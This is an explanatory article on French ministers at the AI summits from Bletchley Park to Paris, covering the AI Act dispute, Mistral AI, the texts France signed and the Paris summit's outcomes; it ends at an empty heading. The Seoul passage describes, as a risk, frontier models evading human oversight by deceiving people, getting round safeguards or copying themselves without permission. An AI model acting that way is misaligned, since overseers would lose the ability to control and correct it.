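# French ministers at the AI summits, from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

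## France at Bletchley Park, November 2023

Governments have met at summits on artificial intelligence (AI) at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. France attended the first two as a guest, hosted the third and was India's partner at the fourth. Throughout, its ministers have weighed AI safety against innovation, and both against digital sovereignty, the aim that France and Europe not depend on foreign firms or states for essential technology, data and computing power.

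For the first summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, brought together about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society, by the UK government's count, and built the agenda around "frontier AI". The organisers' definition, quoted by the law firm White & Case, covered general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". In late 2023 that meant GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT, and its few rivals. In the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ministers argued that Britain could seize the benefits of AI only if it tackled the risks. Piquard (2023) wrote in the Le Monde article *De Bruxelles à Londres, des voies concurrentes pour réguler l’IA* that London also wanted to become a capital of AI, and that it had picked the risks that sounded most existential, namely deliberate misuse for cyberattacks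 or biological weapons and an AI that escapes human control. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had used the word "frontier" earlier that year when they founded a trade association. IRIS, a French think tank, went further and put "smart lobbying" in the title of its comment, *Bletchley Park AI Summit* (2023), which argued that the more general problem of making models reliable also needed attention.

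In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, a law that sorts uses of AI by risk. Constance Le Grip, a deputy from President Macron's party, explained the risk tiers to the National Assembly's European affairs committee two weeks after the summit, in Le Grip (2023), *L’harmonisation des règles concernant l’intelligence artificielle*. The law would ban a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as surgical robots or border control, would carry duties, and most of the rest, such as spam filters, would carry few. In November 2023 the law was not yet in force. The member states and the European Parliament each had their own version and were negotiating with the Commission in three-way talks called trilogues. General-purpose models, also called foundation models, were particularly hard to fit into this scheme because they have no single use. Piquard reported that the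 likely compromise in late October was to put duties only on the biggest models, those above some threshold of training computation or of users in the EU.

### The two ministers

In November 2023 the French finance minister was Bruno Le Maire, whose portfolio included "industrial and digital sovereignty". Under him, Jean-Noël Barrot, an economist who would be foreign minister by the time of the Paris summit, was minister delegate for digital affairs. A minister delegate works under a full minister and ranks above a secretary of state. The digital portfolio has usually sat at one of these two lower ranks, under the finance ministry, and its rank can change while the holder stays the same. The French government's *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2024) gives Clara Chappaz's title as secretary of state, while the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44*, the record of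 a hearing the next year, gives it as minister delegate.

On 24 October Piquard reported that Barrot at least would go to Britain, on the view that British work on extreme risks complemented the AI Act. Le Grip later confirmed that Barrot and Le Maire had both represented France. President Macron did not attend. Le Maire attended on the second day, when the most senior guests met. In the official photograph (Getty Images, 2023), he stands in the front row with Sunak, the American vice president Kamala Harris and the Italian prime minister Giorgia Meloni. Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up then only a few months old, stands behind them.

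There is almost no record of what Barrot did at Bletchley. The photograph's caption does not name him, the British summaries of the discussions name only the chairs, and his only statement connected with the summit seems to come from a press release about the next one.

In April 2023 he told a business audience that France and Europe must have their own AI models, partly because ChatGPT reflects its designers' view of the world and such systems should include French language and culture. He also said that regulation and innovation were compatible, according to the consultancy Wavestone's minutes, *Quelle politique nationale en matière de souveraineté numérique ?* (2023). One of his examples was the EU's rules on crypto-assets, which he said had drawn American firms to Europe after the exchange FTX collapsed. Another was the regulatory "sandbox", in which a company can test a product for a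 limited time without the usual rules.

By June Barrot was less relaxed. AI Business's *France: EU AI Act is ‘Excessive,’ Harms Innovation* reports that he told Politico the European Parliament's version of the AI Act was "excessive" and came just when Europe had a "pressing obligation" to build generative models. The Assemblée nationale's *Intelligence artificielle* records him telling deputies the same month that the technology must not end up with powerful private interests on which Europe would then depend. These positions are more consistent than they might seem, because Barrot liked regulation that opened a market or built trust but disliked duties on the models he wanted Europeans to make.

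### What Le Maire told the press

Le Maire spoke for France in public. In *AI Summit not the place for human rights, says French finance minister*, Computer Weekly reported his remarks to journalists on 2 November. He called the meeting timely and useful, and "a very positive achievement" for Sunak. He recommended humility about the long-term dangers, saying "Nobody really knows what the risks on the longer term might be." He argued that this uncertainty was a reason for companies and states to meet and put in place "the first pillars" of regulation.

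He also said innovation must come before regulation. He wanted rules based on risk that left room for a "European OpenAI", and he warned against concentrating the technology in a few private companies in a few countries. He said Europeans needed "our own artificial intelligence built on the local model".

It isn't obvious how the first pillars can go up now if innovation has to come first. The most charitable reading is that Le Maire wanted a light common framework immediately, and heavier duties only once Europe had firms able to bear them. This fits the worry about concentration, because if only OpenAI, Google and a handful of others can afford to comply, strict early rules shield them from competitors. A minister who fears dependence on those firms therefore has a reason to go slowly. Le Maire did not make this argument explicitly in the reported remarks. Le Grip came close two weeks later,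 warning that excessive constraints too far up the value chain could stop a European ecosystem from emerging.

A reporter asked Le Maire whether one could really coordinate with China, given its human rights record. "It depends if you want to be efficient or not," he answered. He said that leaving China aside would be a mistake and that France had always wanted to keep the door open. However, Britain did not list China among the "like-minded" participants in the second day's senior meeting, and China's delegate was missing from the official handshakes and the group photograph. Beijing said the next day that its vice minister Wu Zhaohui had been present, according to The Japan Times (2023).

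Computer Weekly's reporter then asked how seriously to take the signatories' promises on human rights, when several of them had poor records. Le Maire replied that the summit was "not the right place to dispute about human rights", but did not suggest another forum. He said its key purpose was to define fair regulation and avoid the most significant risks, and added that all European countries fully respected the rule of law. His reply is easy to understand as diplomacy, since a summit that judged its guests' records would soon have fewer guests. But the day before, France had signed a declaration saying that the protection of human rights, among other matters, "needs to be addressed".

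### What France signed

Twenty-eight countries and the EU endorsed the summit's first text, the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or not, and named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as particular concerns. They also agreed that developers of these models have a particular responsibility to test them. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the signatories undertook to support a network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to continue meeting.

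The Declaration put France on record as accepting that catastrophe was possible. This position is compatible with Le Maire's "nobody really knows" but shows much more concern. The Declaration was non-binding and did not require France to pass a law, fund an institute or test a model.

The second text, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), came out of a smaller meeting on 2 November. France took part, along with nine other countries, the EU and ten companies, including Mistral AI. China did not take part. The participants acknowledged that new models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, including for potentially harmful capabilities. Governments accepted a growing role in ensuring external testing of frontier models "developed within their countries", and planned to share results and work towards common methods.

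The text is a British chair's statement of what a session concluded. Under it, governments would act "in accordance with their locally applicable legal frameworks" and would plan to invest in public testing "depending on their circumstances". The UK government went further in its general statement on the summit, writing that a number of countries had signed up to "state-led testing" of new models before their release. A French minister could sign the chair's statement without promising to carry out such pre-release testing.

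Still, the clause on models developed at home had practical relevance for France. Of the ten countries, only the United States, Britain and France were home to any of the listed companies. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, a public body for testing models, at the summit, and the United States had announced one the day before. France formed its equivalent, INESIA, only shortly before the Paris summit.

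### The French line against the roundtables

No French minister chaired a roundtable. Ministers from Canada, Singapore and Britain chaired sessions on the first day, alongside scientists and policy experts, including one from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) shows that British ministers chaired all the sessions on the second day, 2 November. The published summaries attribute no view to any delegate, so they don't show what the French argued in the room, but they are a useful check on what Le Maire said outside it.

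Participants in the session on national policy rejected his ordering. They concluded that regulation and innovation "do not sit at opposite ends of the spectrum" and that "regulation can drive innovation", citing product safety laws and sandboxes, according to the chairs' summaries for 1 November in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). Barrot made nearly the same case in April, including the point about sandboxes, so the disagreement was within the French position as well as between France and its hosts.

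The summaries start from a premise about uncertainty close to Le Maire's but draw a very different conclusion. Participants in the session on loss of control agreed that current models posed no existential risk and that the evidence was too thin to rule one out for future models. They thought that this might justify more substantive action soon, including restrictions on some frontier development or potentially even a pause. Putting innovation first requires a reason to favour building over caution when the risks are uncertain, and the only one Le Maire gave was the harm of falling behind.

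Open models are the harder problem for France. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* pointed out that open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download, run and change, was a core element of the French national strategy and a selling point of Mistral AI. The session on unpredictable advances acknowledged that open models bring transparency and help research, but concluded that "it is impossible to withdraw an open access model with dangerous capabilities once released". If a closed model causes harm, a regulator can order the company to change or remove it. That remedy isn't available for an open model, so testing has to happen before release, which is hard to reconcile with a policy of innovating first and regulating later. One possible answer is that dangerous capabilities were still far off. In Piquard's article, Yann LeCun, director of research at Meta, called the debate on existential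 risk premature until a system approached the intelligence of a cat. That may have been a fair defence of the models of 2023, but it doesn't address the risk from more capable ones.

Le Maire did get support for his fear about who would control AI. Participants in the scientists' session, which a British government adviser chaired, warned against repeating "the concentration of power we have seen with the internet". The chairs' summaries gave less support to his timetable for regulating AI.

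### The fight over the AI Act

On 18 November, sixteen days after the testing statement, France, Germany and Italy circulated a "non-paper", an informal negotiating document, titled *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They accepted the need for comprehensive regulation of AI systems but did not want the Act to contain rules for foundation models.

The three governments proposed a code of conduct instead, in line with the principles the G7 group of rich democracies had just agreed. Developers would publish technical data sheets describing the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would write guidelines, and sanctions would follow only after repeated breaches, as Agence Europe reported in *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation" and objected to untested norms,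 according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023). They argued mainly that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". On that principle, the law would cover ChatGPT, an application, but not GPT-4, the model underneath it, as Fortune (2023) explained.

This is hard to reconcile with what France had signed at Bletchley, where the participants wanted to test models for dangerous capabilities before anyone deployed them. Such tests would make little sense if all the risk came from applications. A French official could fairly reply that the testing statement let each country choose the legal form, and that a code of conduct is a kind of legal form, but a data sheet on bias and intended uses falls well short of testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

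Mistral AI had an obvious interest in the outcome. Cédric O, a cofounder of the company and Barrot's predecessor as digital minister, led its lobbying, according to Fortune. In June he had argued that the Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits the emergence" of European language models. Germany also had a favourite company, Aleph Alpha, which SAP and Bosch had helped to fund. Piquard reported that Macron, Mistral AI and the French industry lobby Numeum had all warned in October of a dangerous straitjacket for innovation.

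A self-interested argument can still be right, and compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small firms. But the compromise then under discussion already allowed for that, because its rules would apply only above a threshold of computation or users. They would affect OpenAI and Google first, and would reach Mistral AI only if it grew to that size, as the French government hoped it would.

Critics objected for different reasons. Dragoș Tudorache, who shared responsibility for the Act in the European Parliament, had told Piquard before the summit that social networks had shown voluntary commitments were not enough. In the National Assembly on 15 November, Le Grip defended lighter duties for start-ups. Manuel Bompard of the left-wing party La France Insoumise objected to a "cut-price" regulatory framework, while Alexandre Sabatou of the far-right Rassemblement National wanted France and the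 EU to stop obsessing about regulation and invest. Le Grip's list of unresolved points covered governance and police use but not foundation models, although the three governments had by then been resisting the Spanish presidency's approach for weeks.

Taylor Wessing (2023), a law firm, described the position as a U-turn that could jeopardise the entire Act. The Commission then offered a text that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall. The member states' representatives approved a final version, and the European Parliament passed it on 13 March 2024, according to the legal study *Defining the Future*. France lost on the main point, because the Act gives European and national authorities enforceable rules with penalties, as BABL AI noted in *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation*, and it covers misuse and loss of control of powerful models. Pouget (2024), in *France’s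 AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, wrote that France "almost sank" the law, and GZERO Media later called the attempt unsuccessful. Both descriptions seem fair, though the Commission's softer text suggests that the pressure won some concessions during the negotiations.

### The offer to host

On the first day at Bletchley, the UK government announced that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit a year later. The French summit took place in February 2025. A spokesperson for the French presidency welcomed the effort to understand and respond to the risks that "certain Frontier AI models could cause", and said that France would be happy to host.

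In the ministers' press release, quoted by Fox News, Le Maire called AI a "tremendous lever for innovation and progress" and said Europe should take full advantage of it. He acknowledged that some developments and uses posed security risks, which he thought were best dealt with through international cooperation. His office promised to stay in line with the EU's strategy for governing AI, a promise that the non-paper soon made harder to keep. The release also mentioned €500 million of French support for AI. Macron had already announced that money in June to fund between five and ten research and training centres, as the French government's *France 2030* (2023) sets out.

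Barrot's reason for hosting was cooperation on security, "a crucial issue for the years to come". He said the British summit had created an opportunity to develop it, and it was "therefore, natural for France to host the second edition". This is a better argument for holding a second summit than for holding it in France. His claim that France was "a European leader" in AI is a more direct reason for choosing France. CSIS provided some evidence for that claim, reporting that Mistral AI had raised $113 million in its first month and that the French state was investing in AI companies alongside private investors.

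## France at the Seoul summit and the preparation of Paris, 2024

Jean-Noël Barrot gave up the digital portfolio between the first two summits. Marina Ferrari, a deputy from Savoie for the centrist party MoDem, succeeded him on 8 February 2024 with the lower rank of secretary of state. Within a month she had to defend Mistral AI, whose interests had featured prominently in the fight over the AI Act.

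### Mistral AI and Microsoft

In late February, Mistral AI, the leading French developer of foundation models, announced a partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI's ally. The timing was awkward for the government, which three months earlier had resisted rules on foundation models so that Europe could have developers of its own.

In early March, Mireille Clapot, a deputy from President Macron's party, told the National Assembly that she wanted Europe to have its own data sets, so that generative AI would credit the first aeroplane to Clément Ader instead of the Wright brothers. According to the Assembly, she then asked Ferrari what she thought of Mistral AI's "renunciation" of open source and its deal with Microsoft.

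Ferrari rejected the premise, saying that Mistral AI had combined open-source and commercial products from the start. She thought it was good news that such a young French company could strike a deal with Microsoft. She added that the company meant to develop many distribution channels, which would give Europe a place in large models and reduce the risk of economic concentration.

The claim about concentration is the doubtful one. The deal helps a European rival to OpenAI find customers if Microsoft is one channel among many, but if Microsoft becomes the main channel, Europe has its own model and relies on an American firm to deliver it. Ferrari relied on the company's stated intentions and mentioned no condition or safeguard that would prevent that dependence.

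Her answer makes more sense alongside the definition of sovereignty she gave in May at VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris. In VivaTech's *Opening & Welcome*, she said sovereignty meant making "our own fundamental choices" about the technology France and Europe use, rather than closing their door. Le Maire had demanded more at Bletchley, where he asked for Europe's own artificial intelligence. A partnership with Microsoft can meet her weaker demand as long as Mistral AI remains free to leave.

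### Two days in May

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit, a smaller event between those at Bletchley and Paris. Leaders met online on 21 May and ministers met in person in Seoul the next day, with China invited only to the ministers' meeting, as CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit* explained. The hosts added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, which suited France.

Macron joined the leaders by video from Paris. The Italian government's *President Meloni's video message to the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) confirms that he took part. He spent much of the day hosting an AI gathering at the Élysée, the presidential palace, with guests including Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Yann LeCun of Meta. Anne Bouverot, by then his special envoy for the Paris summit, also spoke there, according to a photo caption in Axios' *It's time for "concrete action," says Macron's AI expert*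 (2024). Macron also announced a faster national AI strategy, which Ferrari said would double the AI budget in France 2030, the state's investment plan.

On the same day, while Macron was hosting the industry, the member states adopted the AI Act in Brussels. They did so without discussion, according to the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 21 May 2024* (2024). It was the last vote on the law, which France had tried to weaken in November.

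### Who sat for France

It is not clear who represented France in the ministers' session. The programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names only the co-chairs, Lee Jong-ho of South Korea and Michelle Donelan of Britain. The government's companion list of participants includes France and Mistral AI but names no individuals.

*Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, also lists France among the governments present on 22 May. It names Nishida and the German state secretary he met, but no one from France.

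The Korean newspaper Asia Business Daily's *The Government Will Step Up to Ensure AI Safety and Sustainability* does not mention France among the countries at the session, probably because the reporter shortened the list. The article counts 19 countries but names only 16, plus the EU. The Japanese list has the same 16 and adds France, Saudi Arabia and the United States.

France's signature doesn't settle whether it sent anyone either, since a government could apparently endorse the ministers' text without attending. Nine of the 27 countries that adopted the text, including Chile and Kenya, are missing from the Japanese list of main participants.

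Ferrari, the obvious candidate, was in Paris to open the VivaTech fair. It ran from 22 to 25 May, according to *VivaTechnology 2024* (2024), a press release from DINUM, the French state's digital directorate. Ferrari spoke in the morning and said that Macron had announced the new AI strategy "just yesterday", which dates her speech to 22 May. Seoul is seven hours ahead of Paris in summer and the flight takes about twelve, so she cannot have attended both events in person. It is unconfirmed whether another minister, an ambassador or an official took the French seat.

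Her speech is the closest thing to a French ministerial statement from that day. "Between innovation and regulation, we want both," she said, though innovation "should not be squeezed by regulation". This is milder than Le Maire's insistence that innovation come first. She made light of the public's fears, with a joke about human stupidity that she attributed to Einstein and the assurance that "Everything is going to be okay." The contrast with the text that ministers adopted in Seoul on the same day is striking, although an opening speech at a trade fair is not the place for a risk assessment.

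### What France signed in Seoul

France joined all three of the summit's texts. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024) reproduces them in full. Ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration on 21 May. They called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals" and supported efforts to create or expand AI safety institutes. They also wanted AI policy to promote linguistic diversity and sustainable technology, two themes France would take up for Paris.

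An annex, the Statement of Intent on safety science, covered how public testing bodies should cooperate. The same eleven signatories wanted their technical methods to be compatible and hoped to build an international network. They listed voluntary steps, such as exchanging evaluations and data sets, monitoring safety incidents and sharing information about what models can do.

France did not yet have an AI safety institute to contribute to such a network. CSIS counted existing or announced institutes in the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada, and the European Commission had offered its AI Office for the role. France could still sign because the texts also allowed for "other relevant institutions".

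The third text, the Ministerial Statement of 22 May, went furthest. Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it could meaningfully help a non-state group to develop or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it could evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission.

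They then planned to work on thresholds, the points at which such risks would become severe without measures against them. To set one, governments would have to define a dangerous capability, find a way to measure it, and decide how much of it is too much for a model without safeguards. The ministers wanted to do this with companies, researchers and civil society, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

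The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* described this more boldly, announcing that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers had only planned to collaborate, with the ambition of having proposals for others to consider. Still, their plan included a specific task and a date, unlike the general promise at Bletchley to keep meeting. Sixteen companies had also signed voluntary commitments the day before, and those without a published safety framework were to produce one by the same date. Both the proposals and the frameworks were therefore due in Paris, with France as host.

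The Ministerial Statement was also in tension with the non-paper of the previous November, in which France, Germany and Italy had said that the risks of AI lie in its applications. All three now signed a text that attributes severe risks to a model's capabilities, although the ministers' criteria for assessing risk also included the context of deployment.

### From "safety" to "action"

France had started to prepare its own summit well before Seoul, and at first the finance ministry seemed to be in charge. According to the programme in the World AI Cannes Festival's *Exclusive Keynote of the French Minister for the Economy* (2024), the minister was to present the summit's "first axes" on 9 February. At that point the organisers still expected the summit to take place that year.

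In March Macron appointed Anne Bouverot as special envoy to prepare the summit, according to the AI handbook of the French United Nations association (AFNU, 2025). She had just co-chaired the government's AI commission, which published its report the same month. Bouverot has a doctorate in computer science and worked for more than twenty years at Orange, the French telecoms company. She then ran the GSMA, which represents mobile operators, and the digital security company Morpho, according to the Tokyo Forum's *Anne Bouverot*. Her post was unpaid. She answered to the president, so the digital minister did not lead the preparation of the largest AI meeting France had ever held.

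The Paris summit's name changed in spring 2024. In April, Renaissance Numérique's *"OFF-The-Record Meeting" with Henri Verdier* (2024), a French think tank's announcement of a meeting with the French ambassador for digital affairs, still called it the "AI Safety Summit 2025 in Paris". By 21 May, the leaders in the Seoul session were calling it the "AI Action Summit". French officials told CSIS that safety would be only one of five topics. CSIS guessed at the others from a speech in which Macron had described a "battle" over talent, infrastructure, uses, investment and governance, and it expected safety to become part of governance.

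Bouverot wanted action beyond "commitments", according to the summary of a July interview in the Washington AI Network's *Anne Bouverot, President Macron's Special Envoy for AI, calls for action* (2024). She had a point, since the texts from the first two summits consisted mostly of intentions. But wanting action doesn't explain why safety should become a smaller part of the agenda. It could equally have been a reason to finish the thresholds, the most concrete work that Seoul had left for Paris.

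### The Carnegie criticism

Hadrien Pouget, then at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, took up this problem in July. He argued that France had moved the risks of frontier AI down the agenda in favor of a vision based on openness and innovation, and that the vision was not ready. France had signed declarations about grave threats from AI while playing those threats down at home.

Pouget's main evidence was the report of the AI commission that Bouverot had co-chaired. He read it as largely dismissing the risks as hype and suggesting that others were using them to justify barriers to entry, which would leave AI in the hands of the dominant American firms. One example was an American executive order that made providers of computing power report foreign customers who train powerful models. The commission called this an attempt to slow down foreign developers, make economic espionage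 easier and reinforce American domination. Pouget noted that the commission seemed unimpressed that the United States had also placed reporting duties on its own AI companies.

He nevertheless took the French case for a wider agenda seriously. Many countries worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its future dangers, so openness appeals to them. France could credibly offer it because it ranked third for notable AI models in Stanford's AI Index and, like most countries, could not take the strength of its own AI industry for granted. China and India also found France an easier partner than Washington or Brussels, and France had issued a joint declaration on AI governance with China in early May. The commission's choice of risks also supports the French side, since concentrated power, disrupted work and the erasure of languages and cultures affect countries that will never build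 a frontier model.

Pouget objected that adding these risks does not address the others. He pointed out that both experts and the public were inclined to caution about powerful models, and that the AI Act would bind France whatever its commission thought. He wanted Paris to show that open development was a better solution than the security-minded American and British approach, and to convince others that it was doing more than protecting its own companies. Convincing them was difficult after the non-paper and the lobbying for Mistral AI.

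### The plan France gave EU ministers

On 21 September Clara Chappaz replaced Ferrari, who moved to tourism. Chappaz had run French Tech, the government's programme for start-ups, since 2021, and had earlier been a director at the second-hand fashion company Vestiaire Collective. Her title, secretary of state for artificial intelligence and digital technologies, named AI first. She was the third person to hold the post since Bletchley, after Barrot and Ferrari, while Bouverot had been preparing the summit since March.

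In November France explained its plans in *AI Action Summit* (Council of the EU, 2024), a note for the other EU governments' telecoms ministers. The summit would have five themes: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Bouverot would lead the preparation with five thematic envoys, each working with an international group of governments, companies, researchers and civil society. These groups had been submitting suggestions since June.

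France based the plan on a "double challenge" of grasping the full potential of AI and making sure people develop and use it responsibly. It listed concerns about misinformation, discrimination, citizens' rights, malicious use, lack of transparency and the digital divide. It wanted the summit to produce public goods, such as studies of how AI affects work and children's development, open-source tools against cyberattacks, and standards for identifying AI-generated content. The three main results could be a global platform to help more countries use AI, measures to make AI more environmentally sustainable, and clearer and more inclusive global governance.

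The plan partly answered Pouget's criticism, because it was a positive programme that included something for countries with no AI industry. It also matched what the officials had told CSIS, except that safety now came under the heading of trust. But it offered almost nothing on the risks that ministers had called severe in Seoul. "Malicious use" could cover weapons, but France did not mention models that escape human oversight. The words "safety", "frontier" and "threshold" do not appear in the note, which France sent less than three months before the proposals on thresholds were due.

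## The Paris summit of February 2025

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. President Macron had a more prominent role than his ministers. He announced the private investment in French AI, answered the American vice president, and addressed the assembled ministers, founders and investors at the end of the first day (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). Bouverot had led the preparation, and the week before the summit she took part in a round table at the National Assembly's foreign affairs committee.

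The ministers had narrower roles. Chappaz, by then minister delegate for AI and digital affairs, opened INESIA, the national institute for evaluating AI, ten days before the summit. She defended the summit's results afterwards, mainly at a hearing before the Assemblée nationale's foreign affairs committee on 18 March. The published record shows that she set out the French position at far greater length than any minister had at Bletchley or Seoul.

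### Culture, public services and open source

Rachida Dati, the culture minister, organised a cultural weekend during the summit, where artists from around the world showed that they already worked with AI. Céline Calvez, a deputy from Macron's party, asked Chappaz how creators and developers could talk to each other. Chappaz treated this as a question about paying authors, who create "works and not data". She and Dati had announced a consultation between the two sides. Chappaz also pointed to the European Commission, which was drafting a standard summary of training data that would help authors exercise their rights. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish such a summary, so French authors stood to gain from the part of the Act that France had opposed in 2023.

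Laurent Marcangeli, the minister for the civil service, presented a plan to spread AI through public services. It came from a committee of ministers chaired by the prime minister. All state employees would get an AI tool, and each ministry would write a roadmap in time for the VivaTech fair in June. Chappaz cited the tax administration, whose staff used AI to detect some kinds of fraud, as an example of what already worked.

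Barrot, by then minister for Europe and foreign affairs, told the summit that the EU's Digital Markets Act might not be enough to handle competition problems in AI, and that Europe might need open-source AI instead (Hersey, 2025, *Open source, not DMA, is needed for AI competition issues*). The Act puts duties on the largest platforms to stop them from using their position to shut out rivals, so it depends on regulators policing companies that are already dominant. The developer of an open model has much less power to exclude anyone, because rivals can build on the model without asking permission.

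This argument is reasonable for models but weaker for the rest of the industry, because a firm that runs an open model still needs computing power, and the largest cloud providers are American. Openness does not guarantee sovereignty either. DeepSeek, which had startled the industry in January with a cheap and capable open model, is Chinese. In March, Chappaz instead emphasized the Digital Markets Act, which she presented as an ambitious law that would give all companies the same market conditions.

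### The money

Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in AI in France. Chappaz told the deputies that the money was for data centres. A partnership with the United Arab Emirates accounted for €50 billion, and the other backers included the Canadian investor Brookfield and the British company Fluidstack. The projects would draw 3 to 4 gigawatts of power, and France had 35 sites available. The sum is a total of projects announced by private investors, so it is a poor guide to what the French state was prepared to spend.

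Christelle D'Intorni, a deputy from the right-wing UDR group, thought it was too little. She pointed out that the planned Emirati campus would have a capacity of one gigawatt, compared with five for Stargate, the $500 billion American project led by OpenAI. Chappaz replied that all the French projects together were of the same order as Stargate after adjusting for GDP and population. Her arithmetic is sound, since the American economy is roughly nine times the size of the French one. But the adjustment measures national effort and doesn't show whether a French company can train a model as large as OpenAI's, because training a given model costs no less in a smaller country.

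European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced €200 billion for the EU as a whole. According to Chappaz, €50 billion of this would be public money, including €20 billion for giant facilities to train large models.

The summit also produced two initiatives largely unrelated to the race for computing power. Several governments and companies backed Current AI, a public-private foundation with an initial €400 million to fund AI projects of high public value and tools for building open models. The foundation was the closest the summit came to the "global platform" France had described to other EU governments in November. In the final declaration, nine founding countries, including Kenya, Chile, India and Germany, launched a public interest AI platform that appears to be the same project.

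France launched a coalition for sustainable AI with the United Nations and the EU. Its members were to encourage smaller models and reduce data centres' energy use. The International Energy Agency announced a related observatory to gather data on AI's electricity needs, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government business and international organisations*.

These aims are hard to reconcile with several gigawatts of new data centres. Michel Guiniot of the Rassemblement National told Chappaz that climate commitments made energy too expensive for AI, and suggested suspending some of them. She answered that investors had been attracted by France's low-carbon, stable nuclear power, and that they had reason to save energy because they had to pay for it. This explains why a data centre might be better placed in France than elsewhere, but it does not ensure that total consumption will stay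 within bounds.

### The declaration and its missing signatures

The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025) and the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) both list 58 signatory countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission. A day later the Élysée counted 61 countries, according to AL24 News' *61 Countries Sign Declaration on AI at Paris Summit* (2025). Late signatures probably explain the difference, because the Élysée had said that more countries might sign in the hours after the event, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. Laetitia Saint-Paul, chairing the March hearing, spoke of about sixty countries. Calvez said that more than a hundred had signed, and seems to have confused the signatories with the participants.

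All 27 EU member states signed the text, making up nearly half of its signatories. Their governments had voted unanimously for it on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). China and India also signed.

The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. A spokesperson for the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. The government explained more fully that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, quoted this explanation in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI. The United States gave no immediate reason, but Ó hÉigeartaigh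 wrote that many people attributed its refusal partly to the language on diversity and inclusivity.

Chappaz played down the loss. She said that Britain had been closely involved in the preparatory work, that talks were continuing and that France hoped to win Britain over. She still called the summit a diplomatic success, saying it had united international players around common values.

The signatories endorsed uncontroversial values, saying that AI should be accessible, open, ethical, safe and sustainable. They also wanted to avoid concentrated markets, a French theme since Le Maire's remarks at Bletchley, and supported a network of observatories on AI and jobs. They limited the declaration to civilian uses and set no verifiable obligations for governments. Chappaz told the deputies that the summit had led to a joint declaration meant to control the use of algorithms in sensitive areas.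 If she meant this declaration, she overstated how strict it was.

### Leading as well as regulating

Chappaz told the committee, "We cannot be content to consume or regulate AI," and said Europeans must become designers and leaders in it. She argued that the United States and China wanted to impose their technologies and a different vision of them, and that France had to avoid depending too much on solutions developed abroad.

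She presented the French record as proof that this was possible. Since 2018, two successive plans had put €2.5 billion into AI. France had more than 1,000 AI start-ups, which had raised nearly €2 billion in the previous year, and it attracted more foreign AI investment than any other European country. However, a report on the national strategy, available from the government information site Vie publique, found progress less clear in defence, public services and the wider economy than in the strategy's other areas. It also noted that the state had launched the second phase before evaluating the first.

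Chappaz promised to make sure that France applied the AI Act in a balanced way that favoured innovation. She described the Act as a framework for the uses of AI "and not the technology itself". She said, correctly, that France had taken this position in the negotiations, but France lost that argument, and the Act also contains duties for general-purpose models. Later in the same hearing, she said that INESIA's members could assess whether models complied with the Act, which is hard to reconcile with her description of it as covering only uses.

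The American vice president, JD Vance, attacked the European approach at the summit. He said he was not there to talk about AI safety and warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry. Macron answered that AI needed "rules" and a "framework of trust", according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. In March, Chappaz told the deputies that France would stay firm and that a company wanting to grow in Europe had to follow European rules.

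Chappaz and Vance were partly talking about different things. Vance objected to how strict the rules were, and France and the Commission were already moving in his direction on that. The EU had used the summit to repeat that it wanted to simplify its rules, and Chappaz herself worried that the AI Act might slow innovation in practice. But she would not give up Europe's right to apply its law to American companies. A government can consistently want lighter rules and insist that everyone obey them, so the clash was less dramatic than the speeches suggested.

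### Whose data centres?

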